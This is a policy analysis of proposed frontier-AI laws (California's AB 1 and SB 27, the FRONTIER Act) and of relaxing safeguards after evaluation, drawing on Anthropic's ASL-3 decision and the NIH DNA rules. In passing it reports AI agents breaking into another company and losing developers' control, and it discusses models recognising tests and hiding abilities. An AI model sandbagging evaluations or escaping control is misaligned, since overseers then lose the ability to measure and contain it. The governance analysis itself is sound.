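AB 1 also requires developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. According to the Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), the bill lowers the harm required for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Officials could then treat a risk as serious without foreseeing a disaster. Mowshowitz adds that the bill treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

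Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk. The incidents would include losses of control like those of summer 2026, which SB 53 may not cover. California's Office of Emergency Services could then issue emergency orders, including ones to suspend a model's training, use or release (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026).

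Under AB 1, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face within a day of learning about it, and the state could have ordered the company to contain them. The FRONTIER Act also treats losing control of a model as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, provided the model is above 10^26 operations. But to suspend the model, the Secretary of Commerce would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk. That finding would have been plausible, since hundreds of agents had just broken into another company, but hard to make in a few hours. Embedded evaluators might have noticed the attack before Hugging Face told OpenAI about it, though OpenAI's own staff missed it.

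Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring AB 1, and Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, has said he supports it. Mowshowitz strongly endorses it, expecting legislators to fix some technical problems. The bill can start moving through the legislature in January.

### Whether 10^25 reaches start-ups

David Sacks, the technology investor Trump chose as his AI adviser, says that a threshold of 10^25 operations will apply to start-ups. He is right about the threshold, because a training run of that size cost only about $7 million at 2024 prices, and many of the young companies that can afford one will have models far behind the frontier.

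But under AB 1, a company that crosses the threshold does not automatically get an embedded evaluator. A start-up that spends $7 million on its one big training run, and $20 million a year on research altogether, would be a frontier developer with some duties, such as reporting incidents quickly. Its total research spending would have to be five times as high before the state sent anyone to its offices. The objection would be much stronger against a bill that sent evaluators to every company above 10^25 operations.

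The FRONTIER Act protects smaller companies even more. Its spending test for licensed evaluation is $10 billion over three years, which averages about $3.3 billion a year, or 33 times the amount in AB 1's test. A company that spends $1 billion a year could train a frontier model and need only the yearly audit. That seems too generous to companies that can easily pay for a proper assessment. A threshold of 10^25 combined with a spending test like AB 1's would cover more of the models that matter and still leave most start-ups with light duties.

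### Who decides whether the safeguards suffice

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26, which an official may raise | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer, from a licensed list | No licence needed; evaluators certify themselves | The state |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The Office of Emergency Services |
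| Danger needed to stop it | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures, also imminent | An emergency, such as a serious loss of control |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department approves the methods an evaluator uses to judge a company's safeguards. The company can probably overrule the evaluator's judgement until the danger becomes imminent, when the Secretary takes over. This leaves a wide range of risks that an evaluator considers unacceptable but that nobody has clear power to make the company fix. Congress could narrow that range by requiring the company either to adopt the evaluator's recommendations or to convince the Under Secretary that they are unnecessary.

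Anthropic's draft leaves the decision mostly to the developer, because no public standard binds the evaluator and the government can intervene only by winning a court case. AB 1 gives the state the most say, because the state assigns the evaluators and can itself stop a model. The developer still does the first risk assessment, but the evaluators could notice if it is careless.

All three bills use the compute threshold mainly to trigger scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler recommend, and reserve the power to stop a model for cases of specific danger. None requires a particular filter or training method just because a model crosses the threshold. But outside scrutiny costs much more than a notice or a published framework, so the choice of threshold and size test matters more than it did under SB 53.

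Congress may prevent California from trying its version. Obernolte and Trahan also released a discussion draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, which would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek notes that nobody has formally introduced the draft, but that it could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements if Congress passed it as written.

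## California's SB 27: limits on development above 10^25 operations

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit how fast the largest developers can build new AI, regardless of their models' test results. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Menlo Park, introduced it on 7 December 2026, the same day as AB 1. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement.

### What the bill would limit

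The limits apply only to a "very large frontier developer". A company qualifies if it has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development over the past 12 months, counting computation and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving laboratories but didn't specify which ones, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

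Almost any AI company that spends a billion dollars a year will have done a training run above the compute threshold, so the threshold excludes few of them. It matters more in deciding which models the limits cover.

From 1 April 2027, each of these developers would face two restrictions:

- **A compute cap.** The developer may use only a certain percentage of its computation for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research.
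- **A waiting period.** For a certain time after the weights of a model above 10^25 operations last changed, the developer may train it, evaluate it, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. It may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve its architectures or training methods.

The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait, its two most important numbers. The penalty for a violation would be up to $1 million a day or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, also unspecified, whichever is greater. Only the Attorney General could seek these penalties, and he could also ask a court for an injunction.

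California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. From July 2027, it could also slow development in other ways or require developers to use a minimum share of their computation for safety. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes the concern behind these powers as AI progress fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their own systems.

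The bill would also require a developer to publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" on how it divides its computation between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The reports would describe the abilities of its best models and include surveys of employees on how much AI speeds up their work.

Legislators would thus fix the type of restriction in advance, and the state rather than the developer would decide how strict it should be. A company couldn't avoid the cap by showing that its models are harmless.

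### How the cap would work

Suppose a company performs 10^27 operations a month, 60 percent of them for research, and the legislature sets the cap at 30 percent. The company can comply by switching half of its research computation to serving customers, if it can find enough of them. If it can't, it has to cut research further, because the cap is a share of the operations performed and idle chips presumably add nothing to that total.

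| Monthly operations (invented) | No cap | 30 percent cap, chips moved to customers | 30 percent cap, no new customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 6.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Customers | 3.0 × 10^26 | 6.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Safety | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Total | 10.0 × 10^26 | 10.0 × 10^26 | 5.7 × 10^26 |

In general, if the cap is c and the company uses S operations for everything except research, the most it can use for research is:

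S × c ÷ (1 − c)

At 30 percent, a company can use about 4 more operations for research for every 10 more it runs for customers. This gives a company that wants to do more research a reason to lower its prices.

The cap slows a company sharply at first, but the effect wears off as the company grows. If the company in the example doubles its total computation in a year, its research returns to 6 × 10^26 operations a month while still making up 30 percent of its total. The quarterly reviews would let the state tighten the cap before that happens.

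In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give their own example, with a larger cut. The share of compute used to improve capabilities falls from 66 percent to 20 percent, and 51 percent then goes to customers.

### How the waiting period would work

Suppose the legislature sets the wait at 90 days, another invented figure. A company that finishes a model on 1 May 2027 can sell it the next day, but its engineers can't use it to write training code for the next model until 30 July. If the company fine-tunes the model on 15 June, the weights change, so a new 90-day wait applies to the updated version and ends on 13 September. The company would presumably keep an unchanged copy of the May version for its researchers.

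This delay is a small burden while people and older models can do most of the research. It matters much more once only the newest model is good enough to build the next one. If building each model takes two months, a company without a waiting period could go through six generations in a year. With a three-month wait before each, a generation would take five months, and the company could complete only 2.4 a year. Lifland and colleagues like combining the cap with the wait because the cap would slow development at once and the wait would slow it most after AI takes over the research.

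### Why supporters want a fixed limit

Becker argues that AI's "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it" and that the race between companies is crowding out safety checks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said companies know of basic safety practices but mostly don't follow them. "Nobody has the time, and companies are not willing to risk falling behind," he said, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

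A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, but if all five slow down together, each roughly keeps its place. This is a good reason to set a common rule rather than let each company choose its own safeguards, as SB 53 does. But the argument depends on which companies the bill covers. A foreign developer that does no business in California would probably be exempt, and so would gain on the companies that comply.

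Lifland and colleagues, who work with the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, hope, "quite optimistically", that the bill might provide an extra year. Safety researchers could use that time, and governments could use it to negotiate a longer slowdown. The group isn't neutral, since it has advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, but it also published the most detailed criticism of the bill.

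Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 too. He says he would not have done so a year earlier, when he would have worried more about the state applying such a law badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that this makes the risk worth taking. He reports that Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports the bill and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hopes Google will support it.

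### The exemption for smaller models

Lifland and colleagues object mainly to the 10^25 threshold. A company could train a new model with 9 × 10^24 operations and use it for research the same day. They think algorithmic progress is probably already fast enough for such a model to beat the older, larger models that the company would be allowed to use after waiting several months.

Whether they are right depends on the rate of progress and the size of the older models. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows sixfold a year, or about 2.4 times (the square root of 6) in six months. At that rate, a new model trained with just under 10^25 operations would match a six-month-old model trained with 2.4 × 10^25, but matching one trained with 5 × 10^25 would take almost 11 months of progress. A six-month wait would then still slow a company somewhat. If progress has sped up, as the recent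 figures on prediction error suggest it may have, the exemption could leave the wait with almost no effect.

The cap may have the same loophole if research on smaller models doesn't count towards it. The definition of a covered developer also has a loophole, because only spending on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion. A company that spent $3 billion on research, but only $800 million of it on models above that threshold, would avoid both limits.

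The exemption also gives companies a reason to make small models more capable. Such advances would help anyone who wants to build a dangerous model cheaply, which runs against the purpose of a safety law.

Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Removing it would impose a needless 90-day wait on the small models that developers constantly train for tasks such as filtering data. The legislature could instead exempt a new model only if it is no better at AI research than a model whose wait has already ended.

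Start-ups offer another way around the limits. They could buy access to a large developer's newest model and immediately use it for AI research, and this use would not count towards that developer's cap. Lifland and colleagues worry that the large developer would then obtain the results, for instance through a purchase. A ban on such transfers would be hard to write because every company learns from research that others publish.

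### Counting and checking

The cap would start in April 2027, but the bill doesn't require independent verification of the monthly reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months later. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit them. The Attorney General could still sue, but he would first need evidence, and OpenAI's redacted answers to his subpoenas this autumn suggest he might get it slowly. The gap is especially damaging because supporters value the bill for the year it might gain, and that year would be over before anyone had to check the figures.

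Each developer could also choose its own way of counting operations. This leaves a lot of room to manipulate the count, because a chip can perform more operations per second when it uses less precise numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly twice as many with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If a company divides its chips equally between research in 16-bit and serving customers in 8-bit, research takes up half of the chips' time but only a third of the operations, so the company could meet a 35 percent cap without changing anything. Lifland and colleagues add that a company with a wider mix of chips can manipulate the figures more, which is unfair to the others.

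Dean and Larsen suggest a more robust method. The company would log every job on its chips, including the chip time, owner, code and data. It would convert the time on different chips to a common unit and publish the conversion rates. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and an outside auditor would check the result. The company would also publish descriptions of a random sample of the projects it says don't improve capabilities, so that outsiders can see whether it labeled them honestly.

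They count work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work, which is sensible, since a company could otherwise relabel much of its research as safety work. But they admit that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases. For example, an experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. They don't consider the basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat. An error of that size is tolerable if a cap cuts research from 66 percent to 20, but not if the cut is only from 66 to 60.

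### Objections to shares and to a state limit

The pseudonymous AI commentator roon supports other parts of SB 27 but is worried about fractional compute caps, according to Mowshowitz. The worry is reasonable, because a percentage cap allows the biggest company the most research and so tends to preserve the lead of whoever has the most chips and customers. The cap is hardest on a laboratory with no product. If such a laboratory performs 10^26 operations a month and uses 90 percent of them for research, a 30 percent cap would cut its research from 9 × 10^25 operations to about 4 × 10^24, unless it found customers or did more safety work. The laboratory might be far behind the frontier and pose little danger.

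An absolute cap, the same for every company, would avoid this and would also keep companies from raising their limit by growing. But rising efficiency would make the number obsolete, and a wrong number could do more damage than a wrong percentage, either by blocking research that the legislature meant to allow or by blocking none at all.

Mowshowitz expects some critics to call the California bills regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect big companies from competition. The charge doesn't fit SB 27 well, since it restricts only the big companies and not start-ups.

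An easier objection to make is that a single state shouldn't set the pace of a national industry. SB 27 may be the clearest example of the state laws that the draft Great American AI Act would override. Bonta replies that the industry is based in California and that he is "not holding [his] breath" for Congress. Mowshowitz no longer finds it credible to tell California to wait for a federal bill.

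Timing is another problem. Lifland and colleagues say that one of their group has a median forecast of May 2027 for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, and that the others expect it later that year. They fear that even limits that start in April could come too late or be too mild. A California law normally takes effect the following January, so the April date alone requires two thirds of each house to vote to treat the law as urgent.

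### Limiting pace by test results

The waiting period could instead depend on what models can do, applying to any model that reached a set score on tests of AI research, however little computation it took to train. This would cover capable small models and exempt large ones that scored too low. Mowshowitz says SB 27 could lead to limits on capability advancement, so the bill may already give the state some of this power. The monthly reports would give officials some of the evidence they need.

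Such a rule would take longer to put in place. Somebody has to design the tests, keep them secret and decide which scores count as dangerous, and the administration needed two months to design even a voluntary framework for cyber ability. Each new model would then need testing before anyone knew whether the wait applied, although the law could make the developer wait during the testing.

Companies would also have less certainty, because they can plan chip purchases around a 30 percent cap but not around a test score that their next model may or may not reach. A developer would have a reason to make its model do badly on the tests, though it would struggle to explain a poor result if it advertised the model as the world's best programmer. The employee surveys are even easier to manipulate, since respondents would know that a high figure might slow down their own work.

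Test scores are better suited to the waiting period than to the compute cap, because the waiting period applies to a particular model that evaluators can examine. The cap covers everything a company does with its chips, including experiments on models that don't exist yet, so there may be nothing to test until the research has succeeded.

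## Strict safeguards relaxed after evaluation

A legislature could require strict safeguards for every model above a compute threshold, and let a developer drop them once evidence shows that its model doesn't need them. Heim and Koessler would allow this approach for a few precautions such as security, and an early version of SB 1047 had an exemption that worked roughly this way. SB 27's compute cap, by contrast, would stay in place even if a company's models turned out to be harmless.

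Developers would run the same tests under this rule as under one that adds safeguards only after tests show a model to be dangerous, but the burden of proof would differ. This rule lifts safeguards only from models that tests show to be safe, so a model with unclear results would keep them, whereas it would go without them under the other rule.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the stricter safeguards in its safety framework, although it had not established that the model needed them. The framework required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the safeguards also applied to a model that the company had not yet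 shown to be far enough below that threshold.

*Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, describes one of the main tests, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, a technical primer on the models, the internet-only group scored 25 percent and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to 2.8 times the internet-only score.

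The model only narrowly passed, and Anthropic was right not to rely on the result. Each score had a margin of 13 percentage points, so the true ratio could have been as low as 50 ÷ 38 ≈ 1.3 or as high as 76 ÷ 12 ≈ 6.3. The measure also has a ceiling. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release, points out that a fivefold improvement on 25 percent would be 125 percent.

The other evidence was mixed. Expert testers saw substantially more risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but The Stack reported that the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. The model did about as well as its predecessor on short computational biology tasks. Making a working weapon takes much more than a good written plan, and Ho and Berg ask in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests capture a model's potential to help amateurs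 at all.

Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic wasn't certain Opus 4 posed a severe risk, but had not ruled it out (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Under a rule that required proof of danger, Anthropic could have released the model with the old safeguards.

The new ones, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out, included:

- filters, themselves language models, that check requests and answers in real time and block help with biological weapons
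- monitoring and cash rewards to find "universal jailbreaks", ways of wording requests that reliably get past the protections
- exemptions from some of the filters for organisations that Anthropic has vetted
- more than 100 security controls, including a second person's approval for access to the model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them

The limit on outgoing data works because the weights are a large file. At 10 megabits per second (an invented figure), a thief would need more than nine days to copy one terabyte. Anthropic did not design these controls to stop a state that targeted the company specifically.

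The filters needed moderately more computation and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, and 5.2 percent of employees worked in security or related roles. Anthropic released the model despite these burdens. It chose the safeguards because the previous model had already improved at tasks related to biological weapons, and at first the filters covered only that subject.

### What Anthropic's policy has become

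Anthropic said it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold, but the protections have since become a standing part of its policy. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July commits the company to maintaining or improving them for models that can significantly help people make known chemical or biological weapons. The company was still paying outsiders to attack its biological weapons filters that September, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The case is therefore a good precedent for starting with strict safeguards when the evidence is unclear, but it doesn't provide one for relaxing them later.

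Anthropic did loosen other parts of the policy, though not because tests had shown any model to be safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes the February 2026 rewrite, which dropped an implied commitment to pause if the company couldn't keep risks acceptable and turned its strongest future security standard into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful ones. It also said the old policy had rewarded it for not declaring a threshold met, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

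That second argument applies to any scheme in which developers evaluate their own models. Starting with strict safeguards changes the incentive somewhat. When safeguards are required only after a bad result, a developer gains from tests that are slow, weak or inconclusive. A developer that needs a good result to relax its safeguards wants to finish its tests quickly and make them convincing, though it still has a reason to choose tests that its model will pass.

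In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met another threshold, the point at which AI research by AI doubles the pace of progress. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had judged that the model itself did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Anthropic acted before it had proof, as it did with Opus 4, but this time the policy calls mainly for better security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and externally reviewed reports.

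### The American rules on recombinant DNA

Biology provides a clearer precedent for relaxing safeguards. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that an altered bacterium might cause an epidemic, though this danger was hypothetical. An expert panel asked researchers to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss precautions. They recommended stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier, using both secure laboratories and bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them.

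The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, other federal agencies applied the guidelines to the work they funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily. An advisory committee proposed changes, and the NIH director decided whether to adopt them.

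Donald Fredrickson, the director at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the rules clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had lacked advice from experts on infections, who understood how unlikely it was that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, could become an epidemic pathogen. A workshop in June 1977 brought together old and new evidence on the bacteria. Two government scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, also planned an experiment to measure the risk by testing whether bacteria carrying a mouse virus's DNA could infect mice. Opponents sued to stop it and lost, and the results were reassuring.

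But the NIH had not written a procedure for changing the guidelines, which stayed practically frozen for two and a half years. After that, the relaxation went quickly:

- January 1979: the NIH exempted many experiments that it now judged harmless and reduced containment for others.
- January 1980: it lowered containment for some experiments with K-12, the strain that about 80 percent of studies used. Many researchers now had to notify only a local safety committee.
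- November 1980: it lowered containment requirements again.
- July 1981: it exempted research with K-12 altogether.

Under the revised guidelines, the NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before the committee met, the committee debated it in public, and the director made the final decision. The committee also gained 14 new members, six of whom were not biologists. In 1981, two scientists proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Certain experiments still needed review in advance.

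The NIH could relax safeguards for most of the field with one decision because K-12 was much the same strain in every laboratory and every year, so evidence about it stayed relevant. An AI regulator won't have this advantage, because AI companies replace their models within months and a finding about one model is only weak evidence about the next.

The two cases also differ in who decided. Anthropic judged its own model, whereas the NIH, though close to the scientists it supervised, had no product to sell and had to defend its reasons in public. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says Fredrickson preferred guidelines to legislation, partly because he feared inflexible national laws. Members of Congress introduced a dozen bills, but none passed. A frontier AI law could avoid that inflexibility by letting an agency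 relax the safeguards without a new vote in the legislature.

### Comparing the rules with numbers

Whether relaxing safeguards is worthwhile depends mostly on how often tests miss a dangerous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of the models above a threshold are dangerous. Safeguards cost 10 per model, a dangerous model without them causes a loss of 1,000, and a test costs 1. Assume also that safeguards always work and that tests never flag a harmless model.

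Permanent safeguards for every model then cost 10 per model, and no safeguards at all cost 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If tests miss a share m of the dangerous models, testing first costs:

1 + 0.1 × (1 − m) × 10 + 0.1 × m × 1,000 = 2 + 99m

The total combines the test, safeguards for the dangerous models it catches, and the harm from those it misses. If tests miss 5 percent of dangerous models, the total is 6.95, which is lower than the total for applying safeguards to all models. If they miss 10 percent, it is 11.9, which is higher. The two totals are equal when tests miss about 8 percent.

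This calculation assumes a model can do no harm until testing ends, but people may steal it or use it inside the company before then. Suppose testing takes up the first tenth of the period in which the model could do harm, and harm and safeguard costs build up evenly over that period. Protecting every model during testing then costs 1 per model and prevents an average loss of 10.

| Rule | Cost if tests miss 5% | Cost if tests miss 10% |
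|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100 | 100 |
| Permanent safeguards for all | 10 | 10 |
| Test first, no harm possible during testing | 6.95 | 11.9 |
| Test first, model unprotected during testing | 16.4 | 20.8 |
| Safeguards during testing, then relaxed for models that pass | 7.4 | 11.8 |

Starting with strict safeguards is much better than testing a model that is already exposed. But it doesn't protect against a dangerous model that passes its tests and then loses its safeguards. Relaxing safeguards after evaluation is therefore better than keeping them permanently only if tests miss fewer than about 8 percent of dangerous models, and the same limit applies to testing first.

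Real tests also give unclear results. Suppose they correctly flag 80 percent of dangerous models, wrongly clear 5 percent and leave 15 percent unclear. They clear 70 percent of harmless models and leave the other 30 percent unclear. Ignoring the testing period again, the costs are:

- unclear models keep their safeguards: 1 + 0.365 × 10 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 9.65
- unclear models go without: 1 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 21.8

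Moving the burden of proof more than doubles the loss, even when the tests are identical. But even the lower figure is barely below 10, so if evaluators can rarely show that a harmless model is safe, a legislature might reasonably skip the tests and keep the safeguards in place.

The share of dangerous models above a fixed threshold also matters, and it falls as more ordinary models cross the threshold. If only 1 percent are dangerous, permanent safeguards still cost 10 per model, which is no better than having none. Testing first costs about 1.6 per model if the tests miss 5 percent of dangerous models. An old threshold is therefore a bad basis for permanent safeguards. Relaxing safeguards after evaluation reduces the burden on harmless models above the threshold, but it does nothing about dangerous models below it.

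### Why tests miss dangerous models

A test measures what evaluators managed to get out of a model, which may be less than the model can do. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 reports that the model was better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at most AI research and software tasks. Yet on one set of research tasks it scored 0.355, while the older model scored 0.440. Anthropic suspected this was partly because its staff had tuned the prompts and settings for the older model. Both scores were far below 0.6, the level that would have called for closer scrutiny, so the underestimate probably made no difference, though it could have if the scores had been closer to 0.6.

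Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Running more tests would then help less. If two tests each miss 20 percent of dangerous models and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent. But if a model recognises both tests and hides its ability, the second test adds nothing.

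Tests can also become saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that developers can no longer use them to rule out an ability. Anthropic used a data-cleaning task from METR to show that models couldn't do several hours of software work on their own. It considered the ability ruled out if a model succeeded in fewer than 20 percent of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33 percent), and Anthropic stopped using the task for that purpose.

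Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR had to add much longer tasks to its main test, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The original results showed that the length of task models could complete was doubling every four months. At that rate, in a year models will be able to complete tasks eight times as long as they can today.

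METR also added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on those. Models had to design new AI evaluations, for example, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Such tests can still rule out some abilities, but people have to grade them, which is slow and costs more. Observing AI at work is also difficult. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many software developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on how long each task takes.

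When a test saturates under a rule that starts strict, the safeguards stay on. This is safer than leaving the model unrestricted for lack of evidence, but if no good tests remain, the safeguards become permanent.

Finally, a correct test result can go out of date because a model can keep improving after the test. METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* therefore limits its forecast of the risks from further development to six months and assumes no break in the trend. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* shows that the company ran tests under its policy again when it upgraded Opus 4 to Opus 4.1.

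### What evidence could justify relaxation

A regulator can set the standard of proof for lifting safeguards by comparing their cost with the loss they prevent. In the invented example, safeguards cost 10 and prevent a loss of 1,000, so it should lift them only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 percent. If tests miss 5 percent of dangerous models, about 0.6 percent of the models that pass are dangerous, so lifting the safeguards is justified. If tests miss 10 percent, 1.1 percent of the models that pass are dangerous, and the safeguards should stay. If the possible loss were 100,000, the limit would be 0.01 percent, and it's hard to see how current tests could show that the risk is that low.

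Somebody also has to measure how often the tests fail. One way is to train harmless practice models with hidden abilities and see whether evaluators find those abilities. To be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 8 percent of hidden abilities, the evaluators would have to find 36 in a row. But hidden abilities might be easier to find in the practice models than in a real one.

The most convincing evidence would be a model falling far below the threshold. If outside experts remove a model's tendency to refuse, fine-tune it on biology and give it good tools, and it still fails at basic steps, the regulator can be fairly confident. Close results are much harder to settle. A trial like Anthropic's with ten times as many participants would reduce the margin of error from 13 points to about 4. With the same average scores, the ratio could still be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.2, so the regulator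 couldn't tell which side of 2.8 the model was on.

A developer might instead show that its model adds nothing to what anyone can already download, much as the EU's Code of Practice compares a new model with a similarly safe or safer one. A good safety record is weaker evidence than it seems, because if nobody misuses a model while a filter is running, the filter may be the reason. Regulators could learn more by relaxing safeguards in stages. Anthropic already exempts vetted organisations from some filters, and a law could do the same for verified laboratories before extending the exemption to everyone.

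Engineers often bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's August report comes close to being one. In it, the company divides its argument about misaligned AI into eight numbered claims, one of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and then sets out its own doubts. A critic can challenge one claim at a time, which is harder to do with a table of test scores. But several of the claims rely on monitoring and other protections, whereas a safety case for dropping a filter has to show that the model is safe without that filter.

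Letting the developer decide whether the case is good enough is risky, as it was with SB 1047's early exemption. Anthropic's policy itself recommends that third parties eventually determine which developers must make such arguments and which arguments are adequate.

### When safeguards should return

A law could make every relaxation expire, say after six months, unless the developer renews the evidence. Some events should end it sooner:

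- the developer materially improves the model or gives it powerful new tools
- evaluators find that a test behind the decision was flawed
- testers find the dangerous ability in a comparable model
- the model is involved in a serious incident

The safeguards should then apply again while the regulator investigates, or the burden of proof would move back to the public. A developer therefore needs to keep a relaxed filter in working order. Anthropic expects to strengthen its filters against a new jailbreak within days to weeks, which is fast enough only if the filters already exist.

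A regulator should want more evidence before it relaxes security than before it relaxes a filter, because nobody can recall stolen or published weights. It should want the most evidence before a developer publishes the weights, because other people can then train the model further.
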